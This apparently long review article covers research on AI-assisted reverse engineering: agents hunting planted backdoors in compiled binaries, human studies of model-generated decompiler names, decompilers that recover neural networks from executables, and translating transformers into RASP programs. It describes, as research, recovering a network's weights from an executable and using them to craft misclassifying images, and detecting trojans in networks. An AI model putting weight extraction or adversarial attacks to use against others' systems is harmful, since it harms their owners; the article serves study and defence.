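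Intezer recommends that software companies obfuscate their programs to make such copying harder. Early in 2026, a customer told Quarkslab, another security company, that language models had made obfuscation pointless. In *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, Quarkslab's researchers gave agents a series of increasingly protected binaries and asked them for the text hidden inside. They concluded that the customer was largely wrong.

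### Whether a model needs source code at all

A person needs readable source to maintain a rebuilt program, but an agent may be able to work from the binary if it only has to answer a question about the program. Lewis found that Claude could sometimes recognise an audio routine in 2,000 lines of assembly that looked like noise to him, and Klonoa's functions were first named from assembly alone. Hex-Rays' *LLMs have reshaped how we think about decompilation and collaboration* reports that agents can translate between decompilers' formats themselves and that a common format helps them only slightly.

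But language models don't handle every form of a program equally well. Part of Klonoa's code contains tables of addresses, which the disassembler sometimes printed as meaningless instructions. Language models had trouble with these instructions, as conventional decompilers did, even though the underlying bytes were the same. The developer had to mark the tables as data first.

BinaryAudit, a test from the software company Quesma, measures how well agents can find malicious code without the source. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs and compiled the programs without debugging information. They gave agents two decompilers, Ghidra and Radare2, and some simpler tools. In most tasks, an agent has to decide whether there is a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function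 that contains it. A skilled person could find these backdoors fairly easily because the team made little effort to hide them.

In one task, a web server runs any command that arrives in an undocumented part of a request. Claude Opus 4.5 started without any readable code and found this backdoor within five minutes. It first searched the files for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the functions that each file imports and noticed `popen`, which runs commands. It traced which function used `popen`, and only then decompiled that function and read how the backdoor worked. Luckily, the file still contained the function's original name, `li_check_debug_header`, and Claude found it suspicious that code for a "debug header" would run commands.

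Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result at the launch in February 2026, finding 49% of the backdoors. In one of its failures, it located the right function in a program that assigns network addresses to computers. It identified that the function passed text to a command shell, but classified this as a normal feature of the program. It never checked where the text came from, which was a message that any computer on the network could send. More readable source code might not have helped, since the model had already found the suspicious call and misclassified it.

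Across all the models, 28% of the answers about clean programs were false alarms, reporting a backdoor or another problem that wasn't there. Newer results vary widely. In November 2026, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as also finding 49% of the backdoors, with false alarms in 17% of cases. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms at its highest reasoning setting, but found only 9% at its ordinary one. The list had no models newer than GPT-5.4, so it didn't include any that Heumann or Intezer used. The 49% is probably out of date as a measure of what the best agents can do.

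A false alarm rate of 17% would still make a tool useless for routine screening. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor, an agent with Gemini's scores would have about an even chance of finding it, and would also flag about 1,700 harmless programs. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001%, or fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 clean programs.

Looking for programs that are malicious as a whole may be easier than finding a few bad lines in a legitimate server. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, used a model on 9,981 new Apple programs in one day, without metadata or earlier scan results. The model found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had detected and helped identify 30 false alarms by those products. This is the company's own account of its successes,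 so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

Agents in BinaryAudit also depended on their decompilers' output. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a web server written in Go and then returned incorrect data. IDA Pro, a commercial program that includes the Hex-Rays decompiler, took five minutes and produced usable code. Grabowski and colleagues therefore left Go programs out of the test.

In one false alarm, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server ran the value of one of its settings as a command, and cited functions and memory locations in support. In the source code, the server reads that value as a number and never runs it. Grabowski and colleagues could dismiss the report because they had the source, but an analyst with only the binary would have to trace the value through the program.

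## Whether added names help people understand a binary

A recovered name can match the original without helping the person reading the code. The only way to find out whether a name helps is to test what people learn from a program, which few researchers have done. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recorded 48 reverse engineers working on two unfamiliar binaries, one with a language model's help and one without.

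### Two programs, one with a model's help

The project began with a survey of 153 practitioners who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 64% used them to summarise functions, 28% to rename variables and 23% to rename functions. Most (68%) found the models occasionally helpful, 25% very helpful and 7% unhelpful.

Basque and colleagues then extended IDA Pro with the features people used most. With a click, participants could have a model summarise a function, rename it or its variables, identify a well-known algorithm, look for vulnerabilities or explain a library function. They could also use a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, but participants could choose others from the same period.

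Half the participants called themselves experts and half novices. The experts averaged six years' experience and the novices two. Each participant worked on both programs and had the model for only one, chosen at random. Nobody could run the programs or use a debugger.

Each program has 26 functions and just over 400 lines of C. RPC is a server that accepts encoded, compressed and encrypted commands, and Secrets is a file manager that encrypts its users' files. In both, participants had to work out how an attacker could read a text meant only for the administrator. In Secrets, the command `show ../admin/.shadow` reaches outside the user's folder and displays a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities until one gives the same hash, and then decrypt the file.

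Participants explained their solutions in writing. Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 points. This is a fairly demanding test of understanding, because someone who can explain the attack can predict how the program handles an input its author never planned for.

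### Novices sped up and experts did not

The main measure is the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.03), which is below the study's significance threshold of 5 in 100. The experts' rate hardly changed with the model, and novices who used it did not differ significantly from experts.

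Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain far smaller. That figure is probably an average over both conditions, because it is about halfway between 0.04 and 0.07, and the "unaided" scores printed with it equal the averages for all sessions.

Novices could also have doubled their rate by working faster, without understanding more. Earning 3 points in 75 minutes gives a rate of 0.04 points per minute, and earning the same 3 points in 43 minutes gives 0.07. The paper's table of average scores and times doesn't separate work with the model from work without it, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from speed.

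Some of it probably came from standard algorithms. In their conference slides, Basque and colleagues show a decompiled function called `sub_2609`, whose main loop contains this line:

```c
v5 -= (((v4 >> 5) ^ (16 * v4)) + v4) ^ (*(_DWORD *)(4LL * ((v6 >> 11) & 3) + a3) + v6);
```

A novice could spend a long time on this function. The model summarized it as "This function decrypts one 64-bit block using TEA (Tiny Encryption Algorithm)." Naming TEA earned a point, as did naming each of the other two standard algorithms in RPC and the two in Secrets. A summary that correctly named the algorithm could give a novice a point almost directly.

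Even this summary is slightly wrong. The expression containing `v6 >> 11` selects part of the key the way XTEA, a later revision of TEA, does. The mistake doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that the function decrypts data, but a tool that used TEA to decrypt the server's messages would produce gibberish.

Experts with the model spent less than half as long as those without it on four functions that implement standard algorithms, but more than three times as long on two that contain the program's own logic. Basque and colleagues think the experts put the time they saved into the harder code. The model may also have slowed them down on that code, and the total times are consistent with both explanations.

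### Good names for known algorithms, and invented flaws

Basque and colleagues wrote both programs, so they could check every function name against the original. They accepted any name with the same meaning, such as `handle_connection` for `handle_request`.

| Functions | Names from the model | Names from people |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement known algorithms | 85% correct | 66% correct |
| 37 others | 57% correct | 65% correct |

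The paper calls the first difference significant but reports p = 0.4, well above its threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint for 0.04. The second difference is not significant (p = 0.82). Still, the pattern is expected, because a model's training data contains many copies of a standard algorithm and none of a program written for the study.

The model's worst mistakes were about vulnerabilities. When three participants asked it to look for flaws in RPC, it reported a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of a block of memory) that did not exist. All three spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned, included the overflow in their explanations, and submitted a wrong solution early.

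The slides report these as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That figure includes only hallucinations that participants believed and wrote down. One expert recalled spotting another false report from the model, so the true number is higher.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary by the same team, says that model suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. The paper it summarizes doesn't support this claim. It reports misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 explanations, but people working without the model wrote ten of those. The model did not make mistakes more common overall, though only people who used it described flaws that didn't exist.

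Basque and colleagues also conclude that models are less useful on functions of more than about 40 lines. They base this on comparing the ten participants with the highest understanding rates to the ten with the lowest. The top ten sent the model an average of 4.7 requests about longer functions, and the bottom ten sent 9.7. The top ten also asked about each function fewer times, usually on first opening it. This comparison measures the participants' habits rather than the quality of the model's answers. Nine of the bottom ten were novices, compared with five of the top ten, and people who can't understand a long function will naturally keep asking about it.

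### More names without more understanding

With the model, experts' programs had an average of 84 names, types and comments instead of 54, and novices' had 67 instead of 41. (The increase is given as "at least 66%" in the paper's abstract, but these averages give 56% and 63%.) Understanding did not increase to match, and how much the annotations helped depended on who had written them.

| What happened | Associated with | p |
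|---|---|---|
| A person wrote names, types or comments by hand | Higher score | 0.01 |
| The model wrote them directly | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| The model summarised a function, then a person renamed it | Higher rate | 0.01 |
| The model renamed the variables, then a person renamed the function | Higher rate | 0.01 |
| A person asked the model to find vulnerabilities | Lower score | 0.01 |

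Basque and colleagues suggest that naming is part of understanding. To rename `sub_401000` to `charge_fee`, an analyst has to decide what the function does, and while deciding she may notice a line that doesn't fit. If the model supplies the name, she can skip that step.

This is plausible, but the causation could just as well run the other way. People can name a function once they understand it, so a long list of handwritten names may only record what they had already worked out. Skilled people could also both write more names and score higher. The experts did not write significantly more annotations than the novices, which counts a little against that explanation, but people within each group differ in skill too. Patience could also explain the correlation, since someone who works longer has time to name more functions and find more facts.

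The lack of correlation between the model's names and scores is just as hard to interpret. Anyone can generate twenty names with twenty clicks without reading them. If people click most when they are stuck, the names could help them and still not be associated with high scores. The result for the vulnerability search is hard to interpret for the same reason, since people may turn to it when they have run out of ideas, but the three false reports show that it also did real harm.

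The most common successful sequence, a summary followed by a human renaming, occurred 154 times. This could be because people benefit from checking a model's suggestion and putting it in their own words, or because they rename a function only when the summary made sense to them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning readers to three groups. The first would have to replace placeholder names, the second would see the same placeholders but be unable to change them, and the third would see a model's names. All three would then predict what the program does with new inputs. If naming by hand causes understanding, the first group should do better than the second. As in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment on ordinary programming, participants should at first believe the study is about code quality and efficiency, so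 that they have no reason to study the code unusually closely, and they should do the comprehension task without outside help.

### Names assigned at random

Yang, Grandel and colleagues, in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), compared two of these conditions, placeholders and a model's names. Their 40 participants, mostly students with some reverse-engineering experience, each read four functions from open-source programs. For each function, a participant was assigned at random to see either plain Hex-Rays output or the same code with names and types from DIRTY, the older prediction system. Participants answered two questions about each function, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line.

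DIRTY's names made no significant difference to how many answers were right or how long they took. The odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower with the names. Within the usual margin of error, the true effect could be anything from 40% lower odds to 45% higher, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

The average also conceals large differences between functions. One of the four, `postorder`, goes through a tree of data and calls another function on every item. It takes three arguments: the tree, the function to call and some extra data. The important line looked like this in the two versions:

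```c
v5 = a2(a3, a1);       /* Hex-Rays */
ret = (e)(cmp, t);     /* with DIRTY's names */
```

In the first version, the code calls `a2`, so `a2` must be the function. DIRTY's output correctly included a tree and a function among the arguments, but it gave the name `cmp` and a function's type to the extra data. It named the real function `e` and gave it a type that could mean almost anything.

Almost everyone who saw the placeholders matched the arguments to their purposes correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong (p = 0.01). When asked how they had reached their answers, the people who were wrong mostly mentioned the names, while those who were right said they had looked at how the code used each argument. One reported ignoring the types altogether.

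DIRTY caused a different problem in a function that looks up an array element. It named a type `array_t_0`, close to the original `array`, but gave it the wrong layout. As a result, an address calculation that an experienced analyst would recognise as array access seemed to involve a field called `size`. DIRTY also used the name `ret`, which suggests a return value, for a variable that the function never returns. On one question, people shown these names took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer.

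The names did help with a function that joins two file paths. More people answered questions about it correctly when DIRTY had called one argument `str`, a common name for text.

Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders, even when the names didn't fit what the variables did. Their opinions were a poor guide to their performance. Those who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did. On another function, participants answered faster and more accurately with DIRTY's version but often complained that its types hindered them.

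This is a problem for studies that only ask for ratings. One such study, *BinXSight* (Liu et al., 2026), had 27 reverse engineers analyse binaries on their own and then judge whether a model's summaries were clear and helpful. They were well placed to notice mistakes because they had done the analysis, but they could only guess how much a summary would help someone who didn't already know the answer.

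Yang and colleagues also compared participants' performance with automatic measures of how closely DIRTY's names resembled the originals. By most of these measures, participants took longer on functions whose names were closer to the originals. This doesn't show that accurate names slow people down, because each measure gives one score per function and there were only four functions. One difficult function that happened to have good names could produce the whole effect. Three of the measures gave the same correlation with time, as would happen if they ranked the four functions in the same order. The result is still a reason to distrust the measures as stand-ins for understanding.

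### Comments, and newer models

Comments may help more than names when the code is harder to read. *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to comment on assembly code and tested it with 43 people. The comments significantly improved understanding of individual lines (p = 0.031), which is only the first step towards understanding what the program is for. The share of participants who solved the task rose from 31% to 53%, but with so few people the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.189).

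None of these experiments shows how much current models could help a human reader. Basque and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and 2025, and DIRTY is older. The two programs in the Basque study were also small and unobfuscated. Analysts normally run a program to check their guesses, and doing so might have quickly exposed the invented overflows.

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine newer models working as agents without human help. On a seven-point scale of program understanding, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human participants for both programs. Richer versions of the code helped the openly available models considerably but made no significant difference to the leading commercial ones.

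If a model can write an explanation that scores nearly full marks, the written test no longer measures what participants understand. They could submit the model's text and still be unable to say what the program would do with a new input. A study of current models would have to remove access to the model before asking participants about the program.

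## Recovering a network when its source is known

Researchers have no original source to check a description of an ordinary trained network against. Two kinds of compiler provide exceptions, because whoever runs the compiler still has its input. A deep-learning compiler turns a finished network into an executable, and Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

### Networks compiled into executables

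Developers usually run a network inside a framework such as PyTorch, which loads the weights and runs the layers in order. A small device may have no room for a framework, so deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow translate the network into machine code for one type of processor. Each operator, a basic step such as a convolution, becomes a function in the executable, though the compiler often fuses several operators into one function to make the network run faster.

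A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. A conventional decompiler prints this as nested loops of multiplications, and a reader would have to work out that the loops are a convolution.

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes BTD, a decompiler that returns the network itself. It has to recover each operator's type, dimensions and weights, and the connections between operators.

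BTD finds the types with a small neural network, which reads the names of a function's instructions and predicts one or more operators. To find the connections, BTD runs the executable once and records which memory addresses each function reads and writes. If one function writes its result where another reads its input, the two are connected. A single meaningless image is enough for this run because these networks, unlike `decode6`, carry out the same operators whatever the input, so they have no branch that the run could miss.

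For the dimensions, BTD traces the instructions that contribute to one output number and combines them into a formula. With a very small convolution, the formula might be:

```
output = m[0]*w1 + m[4]*w2 + m[12]*w3 + m[16]*w4
```

Here `m[4]` is the number stored 4 bytes after the start of the input, and each number takes up 4 bytes. The first two inputs are next to each other, so the kernel is two numbers wide. The third is 12 bytes from the start and begins the next row, so each row of the input holds three numbers. The kernel is therefore 2 × 2 and the input is three wide. The stride, which is how far the kernel moves each time, follows from the equation

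O = ⌊(I + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

where O is the width of the output, I the width of the input, P the number of zeros added at each edge, K the width of the kernel and S the stride. The brackets mean rounding down. If the output is two numbers wide and there are no added zeros, then 2 = ⌊(3 − 2) / S⌋ + 1, and S must be 1.

BTD can now copy the weights from memory and put them in the right places. This is not straightforward, because compilers rearrange weights so that the processor can handle four or eight at a time.

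### How faithful the recovered networks are

BTD produced a correct network for 59 of 65 executables, and experienced users could quickly fix three of the others. It recovered the 138 million weights of the largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, with an error rate below 0.1%.

To check the results, Liu, Yuan and colleagues rebuilt each network in PyTorch, compiled it with the original compiler and ran the rebuilt and original executables on the same inputs. For the image classifiers, these were 100 photographs. Both executables had to give the same answers with the same confidence scores, apart from rounding. This tests behaviour, so it is weaker than byte matching, but a misplaced block of weights would probably change the output for almost any photograph.

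In a classifier called ResNet18, TVM had rearranged the weights of one convolution in an unusual way, and BTD put about 73,000 of them in the wrong order without detecting the error. More than 99% of the recovered weights were right, but the network did not behave like the original until the researchers corrected that convolution by hand.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a later system, uses a language model to recognise operators. It gives GPT-4o the pseudocode that Ghidra produces for a function and asks the model to choose from a list of candidates, which NeuroDeX narrows beforehand where it can. It gets the connections and weights by running the program, much as BTD does, and handles ARM processors as well as Intel and AMD ones.

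NeuroDeX identified 99.2% of the operators in TVM's executables and 97.6% in Glow's. Some of its mistakes are easy to see in the code. For example, one operator averages the numbers in a square window, and its pseudocode multiplied by 0.00591716, or 1/169. The window must therefore be 13 × 13, but NeuroDeX gave 17. After such errors were corrected, some of them by hand, the rebuilt networks matched the originals for almost all of the 88 executables that keep their weights at full precision. The main exception was a Glow-compiled classifier whose confidence scores differed from the original's.

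Li and colleagues describe NeuroDeX as insensitive to the choice of language model, but their results support this only for capable models. GPT-4o mini recognised no more than 37% of the operators in three networks compiled by Glow.

They also found that about 58% of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18% for Glow, appeared in its test data. A similar overlap had inflated DIRE's scores for variable names. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD's operator model, it identified between 55% and 80% of operators on average, depending on the compiler version. Once they had corrected the operators, the rest of BTD rebuilt every network they tried.

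Many devices use quantised networks, in which the compiler has rounded the weights to whole numbers to save space, losing their exact values. NeuroDeX estimates the factors that convert the whole numbers back to approximate weights. Where these factors differ between layers, it learns them from the executable's outputs on 5,000 images. Across eight quantised executables, the recovered network's top prediction matched the original's for 72% of inputs on average and 26% in the worst case. This is far from faithful, but training all the weights from scratch on the same images gave at most 0.6% agreement.

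Both systems mainly concern image networks. BTD also recovered three small text models, but Li and colleagues know of no mature tool for compiling a large language model into a single executable. The programs that run such models typically load the weights from a separate file, so anyone with that file can read the weights without a decompiler.

### What the reader gets

The first few lines of the rebuilt VGG16 might look like this:

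```python
x = relu(conv1(x))   # 3 channels in, 64 out, 3 x 3 kernel
x = relu(conv2(x))   # 64 channels in, 64 out, 3 x 3 kernel
x = max_pool(x)      # keep the largest number in each 2 x 2 square
```

Anyone who works with neural networks can read this code, which shows how the network's only 41 operators fit together. But `conv1` alone has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights in its kernels, and the code does not show what any of them contributes to telling a dog from a cat. Similarly, someone can understand the 200 lines of Karpathy's *microgpt* without knowing what its trained weights do.

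A better decompiler could not make the weights readable, because BTD already recovers nearly everything the developers had, and they could not read the weights either.

The recovered network is still useful to an attacker, who can use its weights to calculate which small changes to an image will make the network misclassify it. In 20 minutes, Liu, Yuan and colleagues found 151 times as many of these altered images with the recovered network as they did by querying the executable. This gave them a good deal of control over the network's behaviour, even though they didn't know what any of the weights were for.

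### A three-line program for a transformer

Tracr starts from something a person can understand. Its source language, RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to parts of a transformer. This program, adapted from Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, counts how often each letter of a word occurs:

```python
def letter_counts(tokens):
    same = Select(tokens, tokens, EQUAL)
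    return SelectorWidth(same)
```

`Select` compares every letter with every other and records the result in a grid. `SelectorWidth` counts the matches for each letter. For "hello", the grid and the counts are:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

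The grid corresponds to an attention layer, which determines which positions each token receives information from. RASP's `Aggregate` operation then averages the values at the selected positions. In an example from Baker's slides, selecting the second and third items of the list 1, 2, 4 gives 3, the average of 2 and 4. Another operation, `Map`, applies a function to each item of a list, as a per-position layer can. `SequenceMap` applies a function to each pair of items at the same position in two lists.

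Tracr works out every value that each variable can take and gives each value its own slot in the list of numbers that represents a token. In the example, one slot means "this letter is h" and another means "this letter is e". The attention layer needs weights that match each slot with itself. Attention computes averages and cannot count directly, so it first represents the count as a fraction, 1/2 for one occurrence and 1/3 for two. A per-position layer then turns the fraction into a slot such as "the count is 2".

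### Training a network to reverse Tracr

Someone who knows how Tracr works could write rules to reverse it, but Baker points out that the rules would be of little use on any other transformer. He and others have instead trained a meta-model, their term for a network that takes another network's weights as input, to translate those weights into code. They hope it can later learn to handle less artificial examples.

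The training needs far more programs than anyone would write by hand. Baker generated about 800,000 by choosing operations at random and feeding the results of earlier lines into later ones, then compiled them with Tracr. His meta-model correctly predicted 73.04% of the tokens in the programs but had difficulty with whole programs. A token here is one element of a line, such as an operation or one of its inputs. If each token had an independent 73% chance of being right, a program of 20 tokens would be entirely right about once in 540 attempts.

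Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, also report 73%, but they count something different. They generated about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their meta-model follows the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which turns sound into text. One half reads the weights, with each weight matrix written out as a single long list and labelled with its place in the transformer. The other half writes the program token by token, four tokens to a line. They tested it on 1,000 newly generated programs:

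| Result | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| The recovered program compiles | 91% |
| It gives the same outputs as the original | 73% |
| It is identical to the original | 26% |

Their 73% is therefore the share of programs that were faithful, a much stronger result than Baker's. It differs from the 26% because different RASP programs can compute the same function. In one example, the original program takes the absolute value of a number, while the recovered one replaces negative numbers with zero. The number comes from `SelectorWidth`, which never returns a negative count, so the difference has no effect.

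When the researchers gave the meta-model the correct beginning of the program at each step, slightly more of its programs were identical to the original (30%), but fewer behaved like it (only 41%). They suggest that the meta-model produces more consistent programs when it continues from its own earlier output. For instance, if it has put the calculations of two independent values in the opposite order, the original's next line no longer fits.

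The 73% may still somewhat overstate how well the meta-model handles unfamiliar weights. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5% were exact duplicates. Some of the test programs therefore probably do the same thing as programs in the training data, and Thurnherr and Riesen give no separate score for those that do something new.

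The programs are also hard to read. One from Baker's generator begins roughly like this:

```python
v1 = Select(indices, tokens, NOT_EQUAL)
v2 = SelectorWidth(v1)
v3 = Select(v2, v2, LESS_THAN)
```

The first line compares positions with letters, which no programmer would have a reason to do. The variables have placeholder names, like those in a stripped binary, but here the original had no better names. Thurnherr and Riesen write that even these short programs can take a person some minutes to work out, and that calling them human-readable would be wrong.

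Lauro Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, and his colleagues have also trained meta-models to recover RASP programs from Tracr's weights. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) reports that they used meta-models to detect trojans in image networks as well. A trojan is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Detecting one requires much less of a meta-model than writing out a program, since it only has to answer yes or no, but the answer could be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

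### Making the weights less tidy

A meta-model that reads Tracr's weights may be useless on weights produced by training. Tracr gives every value its own slot, so most weights are zero and the others form regular patterns, whereas training produces dense weights with no obvious order. The meta-model could have learned only to recognise Tracr's patterns, and nothing general about how transformers compute.

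Baker tried to close the gap in two stages. For his "compressed" networks, he kept Tracr's layers but squeezed the lists of numbers passed between them into less space, so variables no longer had separate slots. For his "natural" networks, he trained all the weights from random starting values to imitate a Tracr network. He trained a separate meta-model on each kind.

The natural networks look much more like ordinary ones, but Baker trained them to reproduce the output of every layer of the Tracr network, and therefore every step of a known program. He acknowledges that this constrains them more than ordinary training would. A network trained only on examples of the right answers may not follow any short program.

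In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe a way to make such examples more varied. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. From each program they made 100 transformers with different designs and weights, all constrained to follow the same steps. They then compared the transformers' activations, without reading the weights or writing out any code. On a scale from 0 to 1, transformers based on different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting transformers.

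This suggests that an algorithm leaves a recognisable trace even when the weights look quite different. But Sun and Toneva also cite a finding that the relationship between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many. The many possible sources of a stripped binary all describe the same instructions, whereas a trained network may fit two different algorithms equally well, in which case there is no single program that a meta-model should learn to write.

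### Reading weights that came from training

Atkinson avoided the problem of getting realistic weights by using networks trained in the ordinary way, and his meta-model had to recover much less than a program. He took a small image network with 1.2 million weights, reset the last 400,000 and retrained them to recognise one kind of object out of 1,000. He did this 60,000 times, choosing the object at random. The meta-model's task was to identify the object from the retrained weights.

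At first, the right answer was among the meta-model's ten best guesses 47% of the time. The task is hard partly because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the network behaves the same, but its list of weights changes. Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data, and the meta-model's first guess was then right 71.3% of the time.

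The meta-model did much worse on networks trained to recognise two objects instead of one. Its two best guesses included at least one of the objects for 28.8% of these networks and both for only 1.4%. This is well above chance, but the meta-model had not learned a general way to identify what a network recognises.

In another test, Atkinson moved the neurons without their connections. This should scramble what the network does while leaving the overall statistics of its weights much the same. With one layer scrambled, the meta-model still identified the original object far more often than chance, though less often than before. Its answers must have depended partly on statistical traces of training, not just on what the network computes. A reader who trusted its answer would be wrong about how the scrambled network behaves.

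These methods also need large meta-models and many training examples. Atkinson's meta-model has 400 million weights, over 300 times as many as the networks it reads, and Thurnherr and Riesen's is about 1,000 times larger than the networks it reads. In a separate experiment with tiny text networks, Atkinson's meta-model needed more than 100,000 examples just to distinguish networks that accept any string of a's from those that accept only an even number of them. A meta-model for a large language model could not be hundreds of times larger than that model, and nobody could train 100,000 large language models as examples.

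The examples also need correct labels. Atkinson knew which object each network recognised because he had chosen it, but researchers do not know in advance what algorithm an ordinary language model has learned. As he points out, they would not need the meta-model if they did. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tests whether existing language models can work with weights directly. *Meta-Models* (2024) has one model interpret another's activations. These give more direct evidence of what the network is doing, but only for the inputs someone has tried. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* rewrites the trained transformer itself as a RASP program, without a learned translator.

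## Extracting programs from trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted short programs from small transformers that were trained in the ordinary way and had no source program.

Researchers extracted programs from trained transformers to test a conjecture about why some transformers that learn a task from short inputs can also do it on longer ones, while others fail as soon as inputs exceed the training length. Earlier researchers had noticed that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks with a short program in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. This suggested that the networks had learned the short program, but nobody had found such a program inside a trained network.

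The networks have the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, but only one, two or four layers. Each learned a single task, such as sorting numbers, from inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues then tested each network on inputs of up to 150 tokens.

### Four operations

The recovered programs are in D-RASP, short for "Decompiled RASP". A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. Each is a list with a 1 in one slot and 0 in the others. The program computes everything else using four operations.

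| Operation | Formula | What it corresponds to in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s) | An attention head's score for position s when it updates position i |
| `aggregate` | v(i) = Σₛ w(i, s) u(s) | The weighted average that the head then takes |
| `element_wise_op` | v(i) = f(u(i)) | A per-position layer |
| `project` | p(i) = B v(i) | Scores for the possible next tokens |

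Here q, k and u are existing variables, while the matrices A and B and the function f are part of the program. If q and k are both `token`, the formula for `select` gives a single entry of A, in the row for the token at i and the column for the token at s. If A has large numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, `select` therefore selects the positions that hold the same token as position i. D-RASP writes this as `k==q`.

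`aggregate` turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

w(i, s) = exp(α(i, s)) / Σₜ exp(α(i, t))

The sums run over the positions up to i, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP allows unequal weights among the selected positions, because real attention heads use them. At the end, the program adds up the results of all the `project` lines and predicts the token with the highest total.

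This program finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

For the string "obro", the network receives six tokens: a start marker, the four letters and a separator. The first line has no selectors, so every position gets a weight of 1/6. At the separator, `a1` holds 2/6 for `o` and 1/6 each for `b`, `r` and the two markers. The second line uses the letters' shares as their scores and ignores the markers, so `o` scores highest. Anyone who knows the four operations can see that this works for a string of any length.

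### An exact translation with 16 million lines

GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to that list. The list starts as the sum of a part for the token and a part for its position. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their lists together, using its weights. The product expands like (a + b)(c + d) into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line.

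The translation follows every path through the network in this way and gives each path its own variable. For one layer with one head, it produces the following program, shown here without the matrices:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m = element_wise_op(token+pos+a1+a2)
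logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that such a program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, on one condition. It concerns layer normalization, a step that rescales the list of numbers before each part of a layer uses it:

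(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β

In this formula, x̄ is the average of the numbers in the list, σ² is their variance and ε is a tiny constant. Training sets γ and β. The division causes the difficulty. The variance depends on the whole list, so the result no longer splits into a separate contribution from each path. The proof assumes that a fixed multiplier γ′ can take the place of the division:

(x − x̄) · γ′ + β

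This version does split, and the program's matrices can absorb it. In a real network the replacement is only approximate, so the researchers train γ′ and measure how much the network's answers change. They also cite evidence that language models can work almost as well without the division after some further training.

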